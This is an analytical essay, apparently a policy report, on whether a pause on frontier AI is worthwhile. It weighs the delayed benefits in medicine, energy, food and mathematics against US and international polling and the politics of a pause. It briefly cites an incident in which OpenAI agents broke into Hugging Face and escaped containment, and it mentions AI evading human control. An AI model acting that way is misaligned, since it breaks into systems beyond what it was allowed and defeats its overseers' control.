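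In July 2026 Insilico Medicine launched the third and last phase of trials for its AI-developed drug (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The first volunteers had taken the drug in late 2021, so human testing had already taken almost five years. AI had saved perhaps two years at the start of development, but the slow final phase still remained.

To see how a pause would affect drugs at different stages, suppose that discovery takes 4 years, that trials and approval take 8, and that a pause runs from January 2027 to January 2029. Suppose also that the pause delays a much better model from January 2028 to January 2030.

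| Drug | Approval without a pause | Approval with a pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already three years into trials | January 2032 | January 2032 | None |
| Discovery starts in 2027 with existing tools | January 2039 | January 2039 | None |
| The same, but the better model would double the speed of whatever discovery work remains | July 2037 | July 2038 | 1 year |
| Discovery cannot start without the better model | January 2040 | January 2042 | 2 years |

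A pause would not delay treatment for people who are ill today and waiting for a drug in trials, but patients who need the last drug would wait the full two years longer.

The last row shows that long trials postpone the loss from a pause but do not reduce it. If trials took twenty years instead of eight, the drug would still arrive two years late. Advocates of a pause are therefore mistaken when they say, as they sometimes do, that slower AI hardly matters because trials are the real bottleneck. Long trials do change the politics, since no patient would miss this drug before 2040, and none could tell which drug the pause had delayed.

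The example leaves out failure, and better models may help most by reducing it. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety and which ordinary drugs pass much less often. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is roughly the usual rate. The samples were small, but a plausible explanation is that specialised AI has become good at designing safe molecules and is no better than people at choosing which protein to target.

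Choosing the right target takes a broad understanding of a disease, drawn from genetics, old trials and thousands of conflicting papers. A general-purpose model seems suited to this work. If a better one raised the share of drugs that survive all their trials from 10% to 20%, companies would get twice as many treatments from the same number of patients and the same eight years. That would be a bigger benefit than a faster start, and a pause would delay it. But nobody has shown that a better model would achieve it, and there has been little time to test existing models, because a target chosen with their help in 2025 will not reach a second-phase trial for years.

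### Cheaper energy, dearer electricity

In energy, AI's backers promise fusion power, better batteries and smarter grids. Specialised AI has the best record in fusion. Degrave and colleagues (2022), at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a small neural network to control the magnets that shape the hot gas in a fusion experiment. Seo and colleagues (2024) went further with a system that predicted a dangerous instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steered away from it, at a machine in San Diego. Neither system needed a general-purpose model, so this kind of research could continue during a pause. Fusion companies also need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a supply of tritium fuel and a finished power station, and they will only find out whether they have these by building.

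The record in materials science is more mixed. Merchant and colleagues (2023) used a specialised model, GNoME, to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it predicted to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, looked through the list and found little that was at once new, credible and useful. A stronger general-purpose model might choose better among the candidates, since it could take into account how a material would be manufactured and used. Researchers would still have to make and test each one, and testing a battery meant to last fifteen years takes a long time.

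Existing AI could help soonest with electricity grids. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that AI-based tools could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines and shorten outages by 30 to 50%. Engineers already have these tools, but utilities have been slow to adopt them because of old equipment, missing data and rules that reward building new lines over making better use of old ones. A more capable model would not remove any of these obstacles.

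Connecting a new power station to the grid is slow as well. A typical American project finished in 2023 had waited nearly five years after applying, compared with less than two in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Existing models can draft applications and speed up engineering studies, but they cannot manufacture the transformers that new connections need.

AI itself uses electricity. Enlit World reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is a little under 2% of all electricity. The IEA projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That increase is roughly what Germany uses in a year, and it might be larger without delays in grid connection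 and shortages of equipment. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), and companies will not build all of them.

It is hard to use the promise of cheap energy against a pause, because AI raises electricity demand first and fusion power, if it comes, will arrive much later. A household near a new data centre can see the building and its own electricity bill, while the savings from a better-run grid are spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If AI companies promise cheap energy and people's bills then rise, those people may well start to doubt what the companies say about cancer.

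The effect of data centres on electricity bills varies by place. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power capacity for 2025–26 to data centres. But looking at the whole country, Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley, found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. That may not last once utilities have to build new lines and power stations. Still, it is a good reason not to blame every higher bill on AI, though voters may do so anyway.

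A pause on improving models would not necessarily lower electricity bills either. Companies would stop using electricity to train stronger models, but they could use the same chips to run existing models for customers, and perhaps add more chips. A voter who mainly wants cheaper electricity would do better with a moratorium on data centres.

### Farmers, forecasts and hunger

The best example of AI helping farmers on a large scale is a weather forecast. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted predictions of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead, to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, a number equal to roughly a quarter of the country's farm holdings. The date matters because farmers who sow before the rains settle can lose their seed, and those who sow late lose part of the season. That year the rains started early and then stalled for about three weeks on their way north,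 and the forecasts had predicted the stall.

The forecasts came from two specialised models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A meteorological office can run such a model on modest hardware, so a poor country can afford forecasts that used to need a supercomputer. A pause on general-purpose models would not affect these specialised models or the forecasts they produce.

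The programme reached many farmers, but evidence on what they gained is limited. In follow-up phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52% of farmers told the ministry that they had changed what or when they planted. People tend to give such answers when asked by the government that sent the forecast. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from a randomised experiment in 250 Indian villages. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on seed and fertiliser. The experiment used an older, statistical forecast, so it shows the value of a good forecast but not how much AI adds.

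PlantVillage Nuru is a phone app that recognises diseases of cassava, a staple for hundreds of millions of Africans, from a photo of a leaf. Mrisho and colleagues (2020) found that the app identified the disease correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40 to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18 to 31% for farmers. Its accuracy rose to 74 to 88% when it checked six leaves per plant. The model is small enough to run on a cheap phone without a signal. But diagnosing a virus helps only farmers who can get healthy cuttings to replace the infected plant.

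A general-purpose model can answer a farmer's questions in Hindi or Swahili about their own field in the current week, and existing models already do this well enough to be useful. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) pooled earlier trials of farming advice by phone, mostly simple text and voice messages, and found that the advice raised yields by about 4%. Better answers might raise that figure, but a gain many times larger is unlikely because farmers often know what to do but lack the money or water to do it.

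The closest thing to a measured effect in breeding comes from cattle. Since 2009 American dairy breeders have chosen bulls by using DNA to predict the quality of their daughters, instead of waiting years for the daughters to give milk. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that genetic progress in milk yield then sped up by 50 to 100%. The method is ordinary statistics, and specialised AI could improve on it for animals and crops. A cereal that took its nitrogen from the air would be a far bigger change, and biologists have worked on it for decades. They might need a more capable general model to develop one, and would then still need years of field trials.

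More food would help less with hunger than people might expect. The world's farms already supply nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than enough for everyone, yet the UN's food agencies counted about 673 million hungry people in 2024. About 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet. Poverty is the main reason in ordinary times, and war is the main reason for the worst hunger. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2025* sorts the 295 million people who faced acute hunger in 2024 by the chief cause in their country:

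| Chief cause | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 140 million | 47% |
| Extreme weather | 96 million | 33% |
| Economic shocks | 59 million | 20% |

Forecasts and hardier crops mainly address the second row. The causes overlap, since a drought does more harm where people are already poor. But in 2025 monitors confirmed famine in Gaza and Sudan, where war was keeping food from people who needed it.

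Backers of AI could reply that it will make poor countries richer, so more people there will be able to afford enough food. This is their strongest argument on food, because economic growth has ended more hunger than any crop variety. If more capable models raised incomes in India or Nigeria by a few percent a year, a pause would delay those gains too. But the argument depends on who gets the money from AI, and the companies that would earn it are mostly in California.

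### The evidence from mathematics

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a short pause would reduce gains in energy and food only slightly, and gains in health somewhat more. The strongest evidence for a larger loss comes from mathematics, where general-purpose models in 2026 produced results far beyond those of any earlier specialised tool.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The next day OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts (2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, was also resolved that month with AI's help.

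Specialised systems had led this field only two years earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 for mathematics alone, and together they reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later a version of the general-purpose model Gemini reached gold. A prediction in 2024 that specialised AI would be enough for mathematics would have been badly wrong, and the same prediction about biology could be too. Nobody had a list of the theorems that a better general model would prove, so anyone sorting the benefits beforehand would have missed most of them. It is reasonable to think that the third column of the table is too short for the same reason.

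Mathematics is also the field where a more capable model faces the fewest obstacles. A proof needs no patients, laboratory or permit, and a computer can check it in hours. To test a hypothesis about Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait while people's brains age. AI's greatest success in biology is still AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A breakthrough can be far from a practical benefit. One of the new results, from OpenAI, is an algorithm for linear programming, a method that grid operators use to decide which power stations should run. The algorithm settles a question about how fast such problems can be solved in principle, but the programs that operators already have are fast in practice, so the result may never lower anyone's electricity bill.

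Some sciences lie between the two. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, many of which would take an expert about a day. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Theorists who work on fusion plasmas or new materials can now have much of their calculation done very cheaply, and a pause would not take this away, because the model already exists. Where progress is limited by ideas and calculation, existing models may already make large gains possible that nobody has yet realized, and better models would probably add more. They would help much less where progress is held up by war or by a shortage of trial patients or electrical transformers.

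People could dispute which models count as "existing." Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees doubt these can be released safely. The draft agreement would let both companies keep running these models. If a frightened government allowed it, a drug company might therefore get access to a much stronger model during a pause without anyone training a new one.

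## What the public chooses when benefits and risks are set side by side

About two-thirds of Americans say they support a pause on advanced AI when a pollster describes one without offering an alternative. When a pollster offered mandatory safety standards as the alternative, only about a fifth chose the pause. These results are compatible, because someone who prefers a pause to the current situation may still prefer safety standards to a pause. When the question is about a pause alone, people have to imagine what would happen without one, and many probably imagine companies doing whatever they like.

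### Approval of a pause on its own

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned one of the main polls. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The polling firm Verasight paid for its own survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, which puts support at 67% and opposition at 16%. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested the Sanders-Casar proposal in September 2026. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 25% of likely voters opposed the proposal and 68% supported it, as did 63% of Republicans.

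| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

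Support was similar across the polls, even though the proposals differed. Verasight's pause would end when governments passed stronger regulations, which might take a year, while the institute's would last until someone proved AI safe, which might take decades. Data for Progress combined two policies, so voters who liked only one still had to give a single answer. The similar results suggest that most people were expressing a general wish for caution and paying little attention to the terms.

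People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. For example, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results of the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents rated several approaches to AI separately and could support more than one. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

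In the whole sample, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported the pause. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both policies. Their answers do not show which policy they would prefer, and a legislature usually has to choose one.

### When standards are on the menu

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that wants stronger oversight of AI, asked voters to make that choice in June 2026. It gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced-choice questions, each offering two policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of three options:

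- **No regulation:** The law would place no requirements on AI systems, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Ban:** Building AI more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until research proved that such systems would be safe.
- **Standards:** Companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.

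The ban is very close to a halt on all platform-level improvements, except that the question did not specify whether other countries would stop too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of all three contests.

| Contest | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards against no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards against a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
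| A ban against no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

The share of people who chose the ban over no regulation, 63%, is about the same as the share who approve of a pause in the single-proposal polls. That makes sense if most people who hear about a pause alone compare it with having no rules. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. So if the same people answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

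Standards beat both of the other policies, which makes them what political scientists call a Condorcet winner. If a legislature shared the voters' preferences and considered the options two at a time, standards would win regardless of which pair it voted on first. The ban would beat no regulation but lose to standards. It could win only if nobody proposed standards or if the legislature's leaders refused to allow a vote on them.

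This gives opponents of a pause an easy defence, because if a ban became popular, they could offer safety standards and expect most of its supporters to accept them. It also supports Leicht's argument that some careful slowing now could prevent a harsher crackdown later. As of December 2026, US national policy still relies mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies, so voters may feel they face the third contest, between a ban and no regulation. A ban's prospects improve the longer Congress goes without passing standards.

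Party makes little difference. Given a choice between the ban and standards, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, so a majority of Republicans would rather make more powerful AI illegal than leave it unregulated.

### Bans on local data centres

Voters also shifted on data centres, though less dramatically. When asked to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option required the data centres' AI to meet safety standards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them.

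The local ban lost 19 points, while the ban on more powerful AI lost 42. Democrats split 44% to 44%, and independents divided almost evenly. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the standards on offer covered AI safety, transparency and jobs but not noise, water or electricity bills, so people who objected to a data centre on those grounds had little reason to change their minds.

People who want a ban for its own sake are more likely to keep supporting it when offered an alternative than people who want it only because they fear having no rules. This might give advocates of a pause a reason to campaign against data centres, although a local ban can move construction to another county, and many of its supporters may not care how capable AI becomes.

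### How far to trust the forced choices

The AI Policy Institute reads its results as a mandate for standards, the kind of policy it wants. It drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points, which assumes a random sample, probably understates the uncertainty. It also kept people who failed attention checks, though it gave their answers less weight. These weaknesses could shift a figure by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a 45-point lead for standards over a ban. In 2023 the institute had the pollster YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar.

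The wording is a bigger problem, because the standards option came with guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, and the question didn't mention that they might fail. Advocates of a full pause believe that nobody knows how to build guardrails that would reliably prevent either. Anyone who took the option at face value could easily choose it, since it offered safety without giving up progress. But in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in summer 2026, liberals worried that companies would flout regulations or that the government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

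The three questions also left out the ban's drawbacks. Voters did not read that it might delay medical treatments, reduce their savings or let China get ahead. None of the questions contains an objection, although the institute writes that it paired each option with its strongest one. A fairer question would mention these drawbacks and the chance that standards would not work. It is hard to say which addition would change the results more.

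The name of a policy may matter almost as much as its content. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, a rule that would amount to a ban if no company could do so. The gap between 82% and 21% exists partly because people were asked to agree with a statement instead of choosing between policies, and partly because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, not any AI more powerful than today's. Still, advocates would probably win more support by proposing that companies prove control than by proposing a "ban", even if the two had the same effect. But voters might feel deceived if they approved a safety test and then found that nobody could pass it.

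### Hope for cures, little hurry

Many Americans who like the idea of AI that cures diseases also support an immediate pause. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals, and 70% said the same of economic growth. As 64% supported the pause, at least 47% of the sample must have both supported it and called cures a good reason to develop such AI, again assuming that everyone answered both questions.

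The moral case against a pause relies mainly on the prospect of ending disease, ageing and death, which is a less popular benefit. Only 58% thought it was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. The two questions concerned different kinds of AI, so attitudes to ageing may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits Häggström's guess that many people would refuse to gamble on a thousand-year life. The promise of a cancer treatment would probably weaken support for a pause more than the promise of immortality.

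Knowing more about AI does not clearly push people towards one side. Among respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 91% saw cures as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of those who knew least. They were also more likely to see extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% compared with 48%). Teaching the public about AI might therefore make both arguments more persuasive.

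More recent polls show the same mixture of hope and caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, so fear of AI does not necessarily mean support for a pause.

Later that month, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, a better kind of sample than the AI Policy Institute's. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said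 this about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents did not have to give up either goal, so these results rank their concerns without measuring what they would trade.

In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults whether, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. About 36% agreed, 34% disagreed and the rest took neither side, so the public is split on whether there is a duty to build AI. Only about 27% thought that creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits. The survey was published in June 2026, but the responses were collected in October 2025, before most of the year's alarming incidents and its most impressive discoveries.

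Several pollsters have also mentioned a downside of caution in their questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes the most relevant question, which mentioned delayed breakthroughs. Gallup asked in 2025 about keeping safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports on a December 2025 Fox News question that asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of countries like China.

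| Poll | Cost of caution that the question named | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Losing ground to countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |

Respondents chose caution by a wide margin in all three questions, even when it had a downside. But the questions offered a slower or more careful approach, not a halt. The Axios Harris question also made caution sound attractive, because it had careful companies getting AI right the first time and fast ones making mistakes. The word "breakthroughs" is vague too, and people are much more willing to postpone a breakthrough than a treatment their mother needs.

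### Older people are not in a hurry

Bostrom argues that old and ill people should, other things equal, want advanced AI sooner because they have less time to wait. Older Americans show little sign of this preference in the polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Only 12% of the older group were more excited than concerned.

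The Wisconsin researchers found a different pattern when they asked about risk alone. People aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society, at 57%, and those over 65 the least likely, at 44%. But the over-65s were also the least likely to expect great benefits, at 20%.

None of this shows what patients want. Most people over 65 do not have a fatal illness, and a 40-year-old with motor neurone disease may feel far more urgency than a healthy 80-year-old. Pollsters would have to interview patients separately, because an ordinary national sample contains too few people with any one serious disease.

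### What happens when people hear about the benefits

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested a more balanced question soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. It told 2,444 adults that some technology leaders had called for a pause and briefly gave the opposing view of others. It estimated from their answers that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had just found 58 to 61% support with similar questions.

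Hearing the other side may not explain the difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and support was still 60%. The two pollsters also used different samples. A brief counterargument therefore reduced support for the pause by at most about ten points. In the AI Policy Institute's poll three years later, adding standards as an option reduced support for the ban by 42 points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that advocates of a pause could lose more support to a milder policy than to an argument against their own.

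Rethink Priorities also found that people who expected AI to do more good than harm, an estimated 48% of adults in 2023, were especially likely to oppose a pause. That group may have shrunk. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. The questions were different, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but a campaign based on AI's benefits would still start with a sceptical audience.

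Support for speeding up AI development was already low a year earlier. In a Rethink Priorities survey from spring 2025, adults rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, while the statement that developers should speed up to gain AI's benefits, instead of focusing on the risks, averaged −0.3.

A randomised experiment gives the best evidence that talk of benefits can change people's minds about policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so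 the messages probably caused these changes. But the experiment was about regulation and the environment, so we cannot use it to estimate how many supporters a pause would lose if people heard about a cancer drug.

People also have to believe that the promised benefits will arrive. Engagious played its focus groups a "techno-optimistic" script and one in favour of safety rules, while participants turned dials to record their reactions. They did not believe many of the techno-optimistic script's claims about rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use. This is discouraging for companies that promise abundance, although a few small groups cannot represent the country, and a better script might have persuaded them.

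The safety script also had a credibility problem. In July, it relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did little to persuade conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. It gave them a real case to think about, when catastrophe had sounded like science fiction.

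*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages describing harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI more than warnings of extinction did.

If concrete examples make danger persuasive, they may well make benefits persuasive too. The promises that Engagious tested were mostly about the future. An existing drug that everyone agreed only a new frontier model could have found would be much harder to dismiss. One such drug could help opponents of a pause as much as the Hugging Face incident helped its advocates.

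### The question pollsters have not asked

No published poll appears to have asked people to accept a pause that would delay a particular treatment by a particular length of time. Yet this is the trade that opponents say voters would refuse. A pollster could test it by randomly dividing people into three groups:

1. The first group reads only a description of a two-year pause.
2. The second also reads that the pause might delay an effective Alzheimer's drug from 2040 to 2042.
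3. The third reads about the drug and about an estimate that the pause would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%.

Everyone would then choose between the pause, mandatory standards and no new rules. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the named treatment reduced support for the pause. The third group would show whether a reduction in risk restored any of that support. The pollster should also tell people that both estimates are uncertain, because giving a definite date for a drug that nobody has discovered would exaggerate the harm of waiting.

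Support for a pause was 68% in the Data for Progress poll, so it would have to fall by more than 18 points to lose its majority. That is nearly twice the largest difference between Rethink Priorities' estimate and YouGov's. Concern for a sick relative might cause a drop that large. But if respondents can also choose standards, support for the pause could start at around 20%, and the pause would already have lost before the treatment was considered.

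### Stopping together

A global pause needs support in other countries and Americans who are willing to work with them. Fox News found in May 2026 that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

The AI Policy Institute found more support when it asked about shared safety standards with other countries. 55% were in favour and 26% against, with Republicans in favour by 49% to 33%. The question gave arguments on both sides, including the objection that China might continue without restrictions. But when asked about their main goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Only 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public.

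That last result weakens the claim that voters would reject a pause mainly because they want AI's benefits. National advantage looks like the more serious obstacle, but it need not rule out a treaty. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would stop China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Voters who would reject a pause by the United States alone might therefore accept a global one if they believed China would comply.

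There is little evidence from other countries. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and its economic effects, starting from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Parties of the left and right could therefore support the same policy, but the lack of strong polarisation does not show that voters in Germany or Italy want a pause.

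A January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 60% of British adults would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, while 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Like Americans, they apparently found required proof of safety more attractive than a ban.

Opinion in China may be very different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly educated city dwellers, and some people may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes. But the gap is large enough that a Chinese leader who agreed to a pause might still have to explain the lost benefits to a public that expects more from AI than Americans do.

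No major poll seems to have asked people in China or India to choose between a pause and safety standards. India matters because many people there could gain from cheap medical and farming advice, and comparatively few own shares in AI companies. Indians may not answer as Americans do.

### From approval to votes

A popular policy does not necessarily win elections. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll that asked 1,502 registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation who had lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a leading target of the AI industry. The organisation had good reason to want AI to rank higher.

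The low ranking matters because voters choose candidates, not individual policies. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of voters supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Suppose 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who backed the pause would gain about 1.4% of the electorate and lose 2.5%, and so would end up worse off even though most voters liked the policy. The 2% and 10% are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real figures, but people whose jobs or savings depend on AI could plausibly care more about the issue than people who gave a pollster a quick yes.

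Data centres are different because voters can see them. By August 2026, a Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Candidates from both parties responded, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, who backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in the same state, went further and called for a pause on AI models as well. He had won the nomination partly by appealing to fears about data centres. He said that AI could be of "tremendous benefit to humanity", but that even a 5% chance of a disaster such as the release of a bioweapon was too great.

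The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a poor test of support for a pause. The United States holds no national referendums, so Americans could not vote on the policy directly. Lawrence combined support for a pause with opposition to data centres, and Rogers's moratorium would not have stopped anyone from making models more capable in existing buildings. Voters also tend to use midterms to judge the president, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. A Democrat could benefit from that disapproval without persuading anyone that a pause was right.

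Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This gives an ambitious politician an opening. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson told Axios that Democrats were making a "big strategic error" by not using it, and wondered what would happen if Vice President JD Vance supported a data-centre moratorium first.

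AI could become much more important to voters, as 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in June 2026 that most voters see AI's dangers as theoretical until those dangers affect their own lives, but that opinion can then change quickly. Voters opposed bans on automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already widespread. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make people care. In that case, a government might win public support for a pause only after the kind of accident the pause was meant to prevent.

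## What governments would want in return for a pause

Even if its voters would accept a pause, a government still has to consider what other governments would do. Leaders who refuse to slow down usually say both that they want the cures, growth and cheap energy AI might bring, and that they fear a rival will get ahead. If every country paused at once, most of that fear would go away, but the pause would still delay any benefits. What a government would want in return for pausing therefore depends on which reason matters more to it.

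### Washington

President Trump responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown mostly by talking about China. He told reporters that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that "won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the American edge a national security threat. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also attributes the president's refusal to rivalry with China.

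The promised benefits are more prominent in Trump's prepared statements. In his foreword to *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's AI plan, he writes that new technologies could "spark entirely new industries, and revolutionize the way we live and work". He then calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which goes further than not falling behind. A global pause would stop China from overtaking the United States, but it would also stop the United States from extending its lead.

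The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not include a delay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague reference to future laws. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

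The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would address incidents like the OpenAI escape in July. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors' work itself has no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

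### Beijing and New Delhi

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei on 14 September, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance and calling for development "for good and for all" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). China also dismissed the slowdown as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

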